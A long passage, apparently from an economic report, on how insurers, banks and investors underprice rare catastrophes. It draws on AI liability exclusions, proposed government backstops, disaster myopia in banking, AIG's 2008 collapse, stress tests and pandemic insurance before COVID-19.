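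Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial property policies without charging for it. Afterwards they withdrew the cover, which Trout and colleagues say froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. They fear the same could happen with AI. In their worst case, a disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly stopped covering AI.

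### Exclusions

Insurers can end silent cover by stating that a policy covers AI losses or by adding a clause that excludes them. Most have begun with exclusions. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 American insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, and the regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. Many insurers use standard clauses from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes template policies for the industry. One of these clauses removes cover from general business liability policies for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms "arising out of" generative AI.

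The clauses spread quickly. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a count of state filings that rose from zero in mid-2025 to 4,078 by July 31, 2026, with 2,369 in force. One insurer may account for many of these filings, because each state keeps its own records.

Insurers can choose not to use an exclusion even after it is approved. AIG has permission to use one but said it had no plans to. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the clauses until customers renewed their policies. Competition may also discourage insurers from using exclusions. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* reports that falling prices for liability insurance are making insurers reluctant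 to exclude AI, since a customer who dislikes the clause can go elsewhere.

The exclusions are mostly a response to lawsuits over ordinary harms such as defamation and copyright infringement, so they are weak evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe. Insurers also worry about accumulation, in which a single cause produces many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

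Some specialist insurers cover AI explicitly, but CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case. In a disaster that did $1 trillion of harm, $300 million would cover 0.03% of the losses.

John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer explained that AI often can't be separated from the other causes of a loss. If a delivery van hits a pedestrian on a route that an AI system planned, the insurer and the customer could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of AI. One insurer, W.R. Berkley,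 proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because a lawyer mentioned AI. Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad, but Studer's point about causes still holds.

Exclusions also weaken an insurer's reason to study the danger. An insurer that has to pay for AI failures will collect data on them and may require customers to take precautions, but it has little use for the data once it excludes those failures. An insurer can therefore stop studying a hazard even after taking it seriously, unlike the bank managers Guttentag and Herring described, who stopped looking because they had dismissed the hazard.

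### A government backstop

Some losses are too large for private insurers to cover alone, even when they exclude or limit other losses. In 1957 the United States passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to covering part of the liability of nuclear power plants because private insurers would not cover all of it. Britain set up Pool Re, a government-backed reinsurer, in 1993 after bombings by the Irish Republican Army drove reinsurers out of terrorism insurance. The United States created a similar program in 2002, after the September 11 attacks.

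CSIS recommends preparing a backstop for AI that follows the nuclear model. It cites a version by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance or the companies themselves pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-financed fund covers the next layer, in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government pays the rest. In 1993, Kunreuther and colleagues discussed a similar arrangement for earthquakes and leaking tanks, and thought that limiting insurers' losses would make unknown odds easier to accept. Gen Re's sub-limit has the same effect, but the customer, rather than the government, pays for losses above it.

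In a very large disaster, taxpayers would pay nearly all the cost. If AI did $1 trillion of harm and the private layers covered $20 billion, the government would pay the other 98%.

Critics object that a government backstop makes companies less careful. Economists call this moral hazard, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for cases where a company expects a rescue. The developer in the earlier example was worth $100 billion and could earn $50 billion from a project with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. If the developer had to pay only the first $20 billion, its shareholders' expected gain would rise from $35 billion to $43 billion. They would profit on average as long as the chance of disaster was below about 71%, compared with 33% without the backstop. The victims would be much better off with the backstop, since the developer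 alone could pay them only $100 billion.

Supporters reply that governments are exposed anyway. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that no government can credibly promise to leave victims of a major disaster without help, so a formal scheme at least lets it charge for that help in advance. But the charges have to reflect the danger. Under the nuclear program, fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running a safer plant did not lower an operator's fee.

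Trout proposes that developers pay a fee for each AI training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. The government would base the fee on a survey of experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. The method is meant to encourage honesty, but it can't make the estimates accurate if nobody knows the risk. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by at least a factor of 100, which would greatly change the fee. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would justify a fee of $10 billion, while a 0.01% chance would justify $100 million.

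The nuclear model also fits AI poorly because an AI disaster would be harder to define. CSIS points out that the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, so everyone can tell when an accident has happened and which operator was involved. A fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies, and the law would have to define in advance which of those losses counted as one disaster.

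Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already cover some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyberattacks. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and many forecasts place AI catastrophe within the next ten. CSIS answers that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This overlooks any carelessness that the promise of a backstop encourages before a disaster.

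A backstop would not make extinction insurable, because the government would disappear along with the insurers and the victims. Trout acknowledges this, but still wants the fee to reflect existential risks. Developers would pay the fee in advance, so it could give them a reason to reduce the danger even though nobody could collect compensation.

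## Rare losses in banking and investment

Insurers usually cap or refuse cover for a loss when they don't know its odds, but banks have often taken on more exposure to a rare loss the longer they went without suffering one. Financial crises have happened often enough for researchers to compare the reasons professionals discount disasters.

### How disaster myopia builds up

Guttentag and Herring described disaster myopia as a process that begins just after a crisis, when bankers remember their losses and lend cautiously. As quiet years pass, the losses become harder to recall, and bankers' estimate of the chance of another crisis falls. Eventually the estimate is too low to hold their attention, and they treat it as zero. Banks then lend more to risky borrowers and hold less capital, since neither seems dangerous, until a shock they could once have absorbed ruins them.

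Lending to foreign rulers and governments has followed this pattern for centuries. The Medici knew that a royal default had ruined earlier Florentine banks, and they banned loans to rulers in the agreements that set up their subsidiaries. They later made exceptions, and defaults by rulers contributed to their bank's decline. Americans who bought foreign bonds in the 1920s saw no major default for a decade, but by 1937, 84% of the bonds issued between 1920 and 1930 were at least partly in default.

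By the 1970s, most of the bankers who remembered those defaults had left the profession, and recent experience was reassuring. Between 1971 and 1980, Citibank's losses averaged 0.29% of its foreign loans and 0.70% of its domestic ones. From 1976 to 1980, banks' interest rates implied a falling chance of default in Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, although Guttentag and Herring think the actual risk was probably rising. When the crisis came in 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their equity to five countries that were struggling to pay.

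Written limits did not prevent this. Early in 1982, a large Japanese bank told Guttentag and Herring that its highest lending quotas were for the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. But its largest loans were to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada, because banks can lend only where people want to borrow.

Guttentag and Herring admitted that none of this proves the bankers were biased. They compared their diagnosis to the way doctors recognized many diseases by their symptoms before anyone knew the cause. One symptom of disaster myopia is that a bank has little information about its own exposure, which suggests that nobody there has thought about the shock.

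Proof is also difficult because a rational person's estimate of the risk would fall over time too. If a statistician starts with no idea how often crises happen, Laplace's standard rule puts the chance of a crisis next year at 1 in (*n* + 2) after *n* quiet years, which is 1 in 12 after ten years and 1 in 42 after forty. But the rule works only if the causes of crises stay the same. Most international loans in the 1970s had floating interest rates, so a general rise in rates could strain many borrowers at once, and forty quiet years were weak evidence about that danger.

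### Why careful lenders lose business

Competition may prevent a banker who remembers the last crisis from acting on that memory. Suppose a loan to a foreign government has a 2% chance each year of a default that costs the lender half its money. A careful bank adds one percentage point to the interest rate to cover the expected loss, but a rival that ignores the risk adds nothing and wins the customer. The chance of no default is 82% over ten years and 55% over thirty, so the careful bank will probably have left the business before a default occurs.

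Competition of this kind was strong before 1982. Guttentag and Herring report that an average of 66 financial institutions a year entered the market for large international loans between 1973 and 1980. In a survey of banks, 70% said aggressive pricing by newcomers was a very important reason for shrinking profit margins. Banks could protect their returns for a while by holding less capital against each loan, but this left them weaker. They also had a reason to copy one another, because governments are more likely to rescue many banks that fail together than one that fails alone.

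Clear warnings did not change the banks' behavior. In June 1981, Guttentag and Herring argued in a banking magazine that a global debt crisis was looming, and a senior Citibank executive argued the opposite. Some of the last loans before the crisis paid for residents of the borrowing countries to move their own money abroad. Guttentag and Herring attribute the banks' slow reaction partly to cognitive dissonance, the tendency to reject information that makes past decisions look foolish. Bankers who had lent heavily had the most to lose from believing the warnings, and executives who have staked their companies on AI are in the same position.

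### Models built on calm years

After the stock market crash of October 1987, banks began to measure their risk with value at risk, which they estimated from past price movements. Haldane (2009), then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, argued in *Why banks failed the stress test* that many of these models were "pre-programmed to induce disaster myopia". He blamed the data, because the models needed huge amounts of recent, detailed information and the years from 1998 to 2007 were unusually calm.

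British economic growth varied more than four times as much over the 150 years to 2007 as it did in the last ten of them. Regulators required banks to simulate a recession as severe as one expected once in 25 years. The largest fall in output in the 25 years before 2007 was 1.4%, but in records going back to 1857, a typical 1-in-25-year fall was 3.8%. When Haldane added the crisis to the data for a group of British banks, their value at risk rose by almost 60% on average.

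By August 2007, a large Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far a typical day's result is from the average. The fund's losses were part of a wave, studied by Khandani and Lo, that hit funds that trade shares using statistical models. They had little to do with mortgages directly.

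Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how rare such a day would be if losses followed a bell curve. A loss of two standard deviations should happen about once in 44 trading days, a loss of five about once in 14,000 years, and a loss of eight less than once in the history of the universe. A loss of 25, which Viniar had reported several days in a row, should happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years.

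The partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, called their loss a 10-standard-deviation event. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that the bell curve was wrong. Suppose a fund manager sees only a one-in-a-million chance that the bell curve is wrong, but that if it is, losses this large happen once in 10,000 days. If the bell curve is right, the chance of such a loss on a given day is about 1 in 10²³. By Bayes' rule, after one such day the odds are more than ten trillion to one that the curve is wrong.

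The economist John Kay thinks Viniar meant that prices had moved much more than his risk managers had ever seen. That is a more sensible claim, but it still shows how much the risk managers relied on recent experience. The habit continued after the crisis. When Switzerland stopped holding down the value of its currency in 2015, Viniar's successor described the result as a "20-plus standard deviation" event, according to Kay.

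### AIG's guarantees

The American insurer AIG used a longer record and still came close to collapse. One of its divisions sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on a bond. By the end of 2007, the division had guaranteed $527 billion of debt, including $78 billion of securities built from mortgages and other loans, according to McDonald and Paulson's *AIG in Hindsight* (2015). The paper's 2014 version, citing AIG's auditor, reports that AIG had designed its guarantees on such securities to give 99.85% confidence of no loss in a scenario based on the worst recession since the Second World War.

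AIG set nothing aside for the other 0.15%, or 1 in 667. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* explains that an ordinary insurance policy would have required a reserve, but the law did not treat these contracts as insurance. In practice, AIG was applying a probability cutoff. In August 2007, the division's head, Joseph Cassano, said he could not see any reasonable scenario in which it would lose "one dollar" on the contracts.

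The model relied on mortgages in different regions failing independently, but they failed together. AIG had also promised to hand over cash if the guaranteed securities lost value or its own credit rating fell. On Friday, September 12, 2008, its customers were demanding $23.4 billion. The following Monday, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the demands rose to $32.0 billion. AIG was $12.4 billion short of that. It was also losing about $21 billion on mortgage investments bought with cash from lending out its life insurers' bonds. The American government eventually made up to $182 billion available to rescue the company.

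Cassano told the inquiry in 2010 that the contracts would have caused few if any real losses if the rescue had not ended them early. Leon Berkelmans, an economist who had found this claim odd, cites McDonald and Paulson's later finding that the securities had lost at least $10 billion by October 2014. But their market value had fallen by about $34 billion by the day of the rescue, so Cassano was partly right that panic had lowered prices. He had modeled whether borrowers would eventually repay, but AIG ran out of cash long before the outcome was known.

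### Risks that nobody thinks of

Disaster myopia explains how bankers come to underestimate a risk. *Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) models the consequences. Its main assumption is that people think only about the most likely outcomes.

Suppose a bank owns a pool of mortgages that could turn out in three ways, and sells claims on it to investors who want complete safety. Each claim promises to pay $1.

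| Outcome | Chance | The pool pays | Each claim pays if the bank sells 50 million | Each claim pays if the bank sells 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 90% | $120 million | $1 | $1 |
| Downturn | 6% | $80 million | $1 | $1 |
| Recession | 4% | $50 million | $1 | 62.5 cents |

A bank that considered all three outcomes (growth, a downturn and a recession) would sell 50 million claims, which are safe even in a recession. If the bank and its investors think only of growth and a downturn, the bank sells 80 million, and both believe that these are just as safe. That is 30 million more than the pool can support in a recession.

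Then some mildly bad news raises the chance of a recession from 4% to 7%, making it slightly more likely than a downturn. People now think of a recession for the first time. A claim is still worth about 97 cents on average, but these investors wanted certainty and care only about the worst case, in which it pays 62.5 cents, so they all try to sell. The price stays near 97 cents if banks have enough money to buy the claims back, but otherwise it can fall by more than a third, to about 62.5 cents.

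Gennaioli and colleagues make the extreme assumption that investors care only about the worst case, but they report similar results with ordinary risk aversion. They also assume that people neglect some outcomes, so their model cannot prove that people did. Before 2007, investors knew that house prices could fall, but they were surprised by how fast prices fell and how badly securities with the highest credit ratings suffered as a result.

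A follow-up, *Neglected Risks* (2015), presents a model in which a few pieces of bad news change nobody's mind, but enough of them cause a sudden reversal. Investors similarly dismissed individual warnings about AI. The model might also explain the market's reaction to the Citrini memo, which made people think about an outcome they had been ignoring.

Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the financial regulator asked banks which disasters they tested for, and found the tests very mild. One banker explained the neglect to Haldane much more simply, saying that nobody had any incentive to show managers a severe test. If a shock that bad happened, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. The other bankers in the room stared at their shoes. Reminding people who reason this way of the danger would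 achieve little, because they have not forgotten it.

### The cost of hedging against a crash

Investors who worry about a crash can buy put options, but it is hard to keep buying them. Suppose there is a 1-in-15 chance of a crash each year, and a fund pays 2% of its value annually for options that would pay out 30% of its value in a crash. The price is fair because the expected payout is also 2%. But if the fund's other investments grow by 7% a year, the options reduce its growth to 5% in every year without a crash.

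There is an 81% chance of no crash in the first three years, so a client who judges the manager over that time will most likely see only the cost of the options. There is a 50% chance of no crash in ten years, in which case the fund would end up 17% smaller than an identical fund without options. The manager would have made no mistake, but would find that hard to show to a client comparing the two funds. Real options usually cost more than their expected payout, so the gap would normally be wider.

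CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, cut back its protection against crashes shortly before the pandemic sent markets down in early 2020, and missed a payout of more than $1 billion. The decision was defensible at the time, because protection is expensive for a fund that large and holding fewer shares also reduces losses in a crash.

Sellers of protection, by contrast, earn steady income for years and then take an enormous loss. Haldane considers an investor who sold five-year protection in June 2007 against a fall of more than 40% in British shares. By February 2009, getting out of the contract would have cost about 60 times what the investor had received for it. He estimates that sellers who based their prices on the calm decade would have charged nearly 90% too little for protection against the most extreme falls, so crash insurance was probably cheapest when investors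 least wanted it.

Similar pressures affect people inside a bank. Guttentag and Herring observed that loan officers gain influence during a boom because their profits appear in the accounts, while the staff who limit the bank's exposure lose influence. The losses these staff prevent do not appear in the accounts, and might not have happened anyway.

### Stress tests before and after 2008

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a particular disaster, such as a deep recession, and whether it would have enough capital left. The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management made these tests popular, but before 2008 banks chose gentle scenarios and did little with the results. When the Bank of England and the regulator asked banks to test a shock like the one under way, some replied that it would take months. Haldane concluded that banks were using the tests to satisfy regulators rather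 than to manage risk.

He proposed that the authorities set severe scenarios for all banks, partly because the authorities ought to be less prone than banks to disaster myopia. He also wanted the tests to count the damage that banks do to one another when they all sell assets at once. Directors would have to say how they would respond, and banks would publish the results.

Supervisors have since adopted much of this. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest banks, told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, and published the results bank by bank. The banks raised most of the money from private investors, and confidence in them recovered. Large American banks have faced regular tests since, and they had far more capital when the pandemic began than in 2007. They came through it without a crisis, though government support for their borrowers also helped.

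Bank stress tests have missed several failures. In July 2010, Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test, and four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, passed in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. It had not yet faced the main American test, and the previous year's test scenario had long-term interest rates falling.

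Stress tests seem to make banks stronger in general, but they don't reliably identify the shock that will cause the next failure. Supervisors can share the bankers' optimism, as Guttentag and Herring warned in 1986. After the debt crisis, regulators demanded extra capital mostly for loans to countries that were already in trouble.

A reverse stress test deals with part of this problem by starting from the bank's failure and working backward to its possible causes, so nobody has to agree on a likely scenario first. Britain's regulator had proposed such tests by the time of Haldane's speech and later required them of banks and insurers.

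If AIG had assumed that it had run out of cash and worked backward, it could have found the cause in its own contracts. They specified how far prices had to fall before it owed its customers money, and how a downgrade would increase the amount. This exercise, called a reverse stress test, requires no probabilities, but managers must still decide which causes to take seriously and can dismiss an alarming one as too unlikely. Firms seldom publish their reverse stress tests, so there is little evidence on how often the tests change decisions.

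### What carries over to AI

Disaster myopia is a theory about forgetting past shocks, so it does not fully explain why people discount an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. Explanations based on competition, pay and reliance on data from calm periods still apply, because none of them requires a past disaster.

Financial crises also give people a chance to learn. Haldane counted three that threatened the whole system, in 1987, 1998 and 2007. Each left behind data and people who could change the rules. Human extinction would leave neither, so no record that people can consult will ever include one. A model of extinction risk based only on human experience would have the same flaw as a value-at-risk model based on the years from 1998 to 2007, but nobody could ever correct it by adding data from the missing disaster.

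The failure of the risk models is also a reason to distrust extremely low estimates. Suppose an investor's reasoning implies a one-in-a-million chance of AI catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The same doubt matters much less for the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is large compared with the risk that a modest chance of error would add.

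Smaller AI disasters could provide some of the missing experience. A failure that caused losses at thousands of companies would give insurers claims to study and make the danger easier to recall. But Haldane thinks that confidence in the methods banks adopted after earlier crises, value at risk after 1987 and stress tests after 1998, helped fuel the boom that ended in 2007. If companies responded to an AI disaster by fixing its immediate cause, they might likewise feel safe enough to take greater risks with more capable systems.

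Guttentag and Herring accepted that banks cannot prepare for many unlikely catastrophes, such as nuclear war, but thought this was no excuse for ignoring shocks whose effects a bank could limit. The same distinction applies to AI. A bank cannot protect itself against extinction, but it can work out how much it would lose if a month-long power cut or the failure of a widely used AI model bankrupted many of its borrowers at once, and then lend less to them.

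## Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Unlike AI catastrophe, which has never happened and sounds to many people like a film plot, pandemics had happened repeatedly before 2020. Experts had warned of another, and anyone could estimate the odds from history. If professional risk-takers discount AI catastrophe mainly because it has no precedent, they should have been much better prepared for COVID-19.

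### The odds before 2020

Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in 102 years is about 4% a year, which gives an 11% chance of at least one during a standard three-year executive award and a 25% chance during a chief executive's average seven-year tenure. *The Unprecedented Stock Market Reaction to COVID-19* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2020) puts the death toll of the 1918 flu at 2% of the world's population. One pandemic on that scale in 102 years still suggests a chance of about 1% a year, twice the 0.5% cutoff in the EU's capital rule for insurers.

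John Doyle, the Marsh chief executive who later warned about AI exclusions, told Congress in November 2020 that the World Economic Forum's yearly risk report had pointed to the danger of a pandemic for many years (Doyle, 2020). But *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) reports that the Forum's edition of January 15, 2020 ranked infectious diseases only tenth for impact and rated them quite unlikely. It also cites a March 2019 study by researchers in Wuhan, which concluded that bats would be the source of future SARS-like outbreaks and that one in China was increasingly probable.

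Life insurers had prepared, at least on paper. EU rules require them to hold enough capital for a year in which an extra 1.5 of every 1,000 people they insure die. Regulators chose that figure with pandemics in mind. Deaths are easy to count, and the records go back more than a century. Regulators had no comparable figure for the income that businesses would lose in a pandemic.

### What companies told their shareholders

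American listed companies describe their main business risks in a section of their annual reports. In 2018, fewer than 21% of 2,427 companies used any pandemic-related term in that section. The count covered 18 terms, including "epidemic", "SARS" and "swine flu", and left out health care companies and drug makers, which use such words in their ordinary work. Only 12.6% of the reports contained the word "pandemic" itself.

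Some exposed businesses did mention the danger. Among restaurant and hotel companies, 75% used at least one of the terms, compared with about 30% of retailers and under 6% of oil companies. Oil shares then lost nearly 60% between February 3 and March 23, 2020, more than shares in any other industry, although a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia caused part of the fall.

The industries that mentioned pandemics most lost slightly less than the others. If managers had judged their exposure well, these industries would have lost the most. The correlation between mentions and share returns was 0.137, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 44 industries. Food companies probably account for some of the correlation, because they often mention disease and their sales held up when people stocked their kitchens. An investor could have learned almost nothing from these reports about which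 industries would suffer. *The Invisible Risk* (2020), based on disclosures collected by hand, concludes that managers systematically underestimated their exposure. Fund managers did much the same in their own documents. *Pandemic Disclosures*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that mutual funds cited natural disasters far more often than public health between 2010 and 2019.

Mentioning a pandemic also did not mean that a company had prepared for one. The insurer CNO Financial Group used the word more than any other company in the count, but its two paragraphs on disasters gave no details of what a pandemic would do to it. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *The Spread of COVID-19 Disclosures*, tracked 3,644 American companies and found that 99.6% had mentioned the virus by the end of May 2020. Moderna was early, on January 22, because it was developing a vaccine, and Starbucks mentioned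 it on January 28 because of its business in China.

### Insurance before the pandemic

Most business property policies pay for lost income only if something physically damages the premises, which a virus does not obviously do. Insurers had also taken steps to avoid paying. In July 2006 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies, filed a template clause excluding losses from viruses and bacteria (Podoshen, 2006, *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus*). Its circular mentioned the "specter of pandemic" (Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, *Coronavirus Insurance Coverage Update*). Another such organization filed its own exclusion that autumn, with avian flu in mind (Insurance Journal, 2006).

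American insurers therefore took the danger seriously 14 years before COVID-19, and responded by excluding it from coverage, which left their customers to bear the risk. Howard Kunreuther, who helped run the pricing experiments with actuaries, told Knowledge at Wharton that businesses "didn't realize that they had been excluded".

In May 2018, Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and Metabiota, a company that modeled outbreaks, launched PathogenRX, an insurance policy to replace income that businesses lost in an epidemic. It was a parametric policy, which paid an agreed sum when a measurement passed a set level, so customers would not have to argue about damage. Marsh discussed it with hotels, casinos and sports businesses, but no company had bought it when the pandemic began, according to Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020).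 Peter Lacovara of Marsh said that a customer could still have bought cover for a new coronavirus as late as November 2019. By April 2020 he was getting calls about the policy every day, but it now excluded COVID-19.

In Twin Cities Business' *Is Pandemic Insurance the Answer?*, Steve Christenson, an executive at a Marsh subsidiary, explained the lack of PathogenRX sales: "Nobody really felt that the risk was there and was worthy of the premiums." Customers who saw no risk were wrong about the odds, but those who thought the price too high may have been right, since insurers charge extra for uncertain odds. Like other parametric insurance, PathogenRX could also pay nothing to a business with heavy losses if the measurement that triggered payment fell just short. If many companies had wanted it, Munich Re could not have covered them all, because every customer would have claimed at once.

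The All England Lawn Tennis Club, which runs Wimbledon, did have pandemic insurance. Insurance Journal (2020) reported an analyst's estimate that the club had paid about £1.5 million a year for it since the 2003 SARS outbreak, or £25.5 million over 17 years. After the club canceled the 2020 tournament, its accounts showed £157 million received from insurers and another £17 million deferred to the following year, according to Insider Sport's *AELTC suffers 98% revenue dip despite insurance policy offset* (2021). The widely quoted figure of £114 million was an early estimate. Revenue fell from £292 million to under £4 million, but the club made an operating profit of £40.5 million.

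At that premium, a £174 million payout would be a fair bet if the insurers expected to pay about once in 116 years. Wimbledon went ahead during the pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009, so the premium was not obviously too low, and the club was lucky to collect so soon. For most of the 17 years it received nothing in return for its premiums. The club also has no outside shareholders to compare its results with those of an uninsured rival, which may have made it easier to keep paying. In June 2020 its chief executive said that such cover would not be available the next year, according to The Star's *British tennis financially stable despite cancellation, says Lewis* (2020).

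### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2014 an Ebola epidemic in West Africa grew quickly while governments and aid agencies looked for money. The World Bank responded by selling $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if a pandemic met certain conditions, and the World Bank would give that money to poor countries. Germany, Japan and Australia paid the interest. Contracts with reinsurers added $105 million of cover.

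Investors wanted more of the bonds than the World Bank had to sell. Interest on the two classes of bond was 6.9 and 11.5 percentage points above a standard bank lending rate, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* put the cost of the cover at about $36 million a year for a maximum of $430 million. That would be a fair price if the full amount came due every 12 years, but influenza pandemics had come about every 25. The comparison is rough because the bonds also covered Ebola and other diseases, but these investors were clearly not treating the probability as zero. They were paid enough to take on a danger that hotel companies ignored.

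The conditions for payment were the main problem. The prospectus was 386 pages long, and its conditions for Ebola included at least 20 deaths in each of two countries. When Ebola killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018, few died across the border, so the bonds paid nothing. For a coronavirus, nobody checked the conditions until an outbreak had lasted 12 weeks. COVID-19 met them on April 16, 2020, after almost 150,000 deaths. The bonds and the reinsurers paid $195.84 million, the most the scheme allowed for a coronavirus. The World Bank planned to spend more than 800 times as much on the pandemic over 15 months.

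Delay mattered because the cost of fighting an outbreak rises quickly. In the 2014 epidemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated the cost of an effective response at $5 million in the first month. Three months later its estimate was $71 million, and a month after that it was $490 million.

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that the bond's payout conditions had to be complicated and met only late, since investors would not have accepted a high chance of losing their money. She and the Center for Global Development also thought that the World Bank had no need to pay others to bear a loss it could easily afford. Defenders replied that a first attempt is never perfect, and GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* argued that only institutional investors had enough money to absorb such risks.

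The pandemic also showed investors that the bonds were less useful than they had thought. People buy catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with share prices, but the pandemic bonds lost money at the same time as other investments. One investor said his firm would probably have bought a new series if it had excluded COVID-19, but the World Bank never issued one.

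### Share prices in early 2020

China reported the first cases to the WHO on December 31, 2019, and confirmed on January 20 that the virus spread between people. The WHO declared an international emergency on January 30. The S&P 500 kept rising until February 19, by which time more than 2,000 people had died in China. The index then fell by about a third in less than five weeks.

Professional investors had been taking more risk. Between February 6 and 13, 2020, Bank of America surveyed about 200 fund managers, of whom 26% named the American election as the biggest tail risk, 22% a collapse in bond prices and 21% the coronavirus (ThinkAdvisor, *Fund Managers' Bullishness Tapers Off in February*, 2020). Their cash holdings were the lowest since 2013. They expected the S&P 500 to rise another 2.7% before it peaked (Bloomberg, *Bank of America finds fund managers slashing growth outlook on virus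 woes*, 2020), but it peaked the day after Bloomberg's report. In March the net share of managers expecting stronger growth fell by 67 percentage points, the biggest monthly drop since the survey first included the question in 1994 (ThinkAdvisor, *Historic Collapse in Global Fund Manager Sentiment*, 2020).

Company executives were slow too. Ramelli and Wagner found that the first conference call with investors to mention the virus was United Airlines' on January 22. A month later, only about 30% of calls mentioned it. It took until the second week of March, when the disaster was already obvious, for nearly all of them to discuss it.

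Investors' apparent neglect of pandemic risk was consistent with the historical record. Baker and colleagues read newspaper accounts of the more than 1,100 days since 1900 on which the American stock market moved by more than 2.5%. Journalists had not blamed a pandemic for any of these moves before February 24, 2020. The Dow Jones index rose over most of 1918 and 1919, during the deadliest influenza pandemic on record. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 did little economic damage, although each killed a larger share of Americans than COVID-19 had by June 2020.

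Baker and colleagues think 2020 was different mainly because governments closed businesses and people stayed at home, in an economy that had come to depend on face-to-face services. Governments had never closed businesses on such a scale. An investor who had studied every previous pandemic would have estimated the deaths well and the financial loss very poorly.

Share prices can reach a record even when investors see some danger, because a 10% chance of a one-third fall would justify a price only about 3% lower. Some investors did pay for protection. *Pandemic tail risk* (Breugem, Corvino and colleagues, 2024) used put options to measure how much extra investors paid to insure against very large falls. For the S&P 500 as a whole, the measure rose only from 0.157 to 0.167 before the peak, then jumped to 0.54. But for industries in which few employees could work from home, it began rising at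 the start of February.

That result is less impressive than it seems. Those industries included makers of household staples, and the group's shares fell about as much as the market in the crash. Investors may have noticed that something was wrong without working out who would be hurt. Anyone who ignored the virus and held an index fund was back at the February peak by August 2020, helped by enormous government support.

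The charge of neglect is strongest for the years before 2020, when companies had time to buy insurance and chose not to, and for mid-February 2020, when fund managers were reducing their cash holdings. It is much weaker for investors who failed in January to predict the lockdowns.

### Who paid

Governments bore much of the cost, and insurers and their customers went to court over the rest. In Britain, some policies covered business lost because of an infectious disease nearby, or because the authorities had restricted access to the premises. Insurers disputed many of the claims, and their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked the courts to interpret 21 policy wordings from eight insurers. The FCA said the case could affect 370,000 policyholders with 700 types of policy.

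The Supreme Court had to decide, among other things, what had caused the losses. If a pub claimed because there was COVID-19 in its town, an insurer could reply that the national epidemic would have emptied the pub anyway. In January 2021 the court rejected that reasoning, overruled an earlier judgment the insurers had relied on, and largely found for the policyholders. By March 2023 insurers had paid £1.41 billion to settle 36,904 claims and another £295 million in interim payments (FCA, *Business interruption insurance test case*, 2023).

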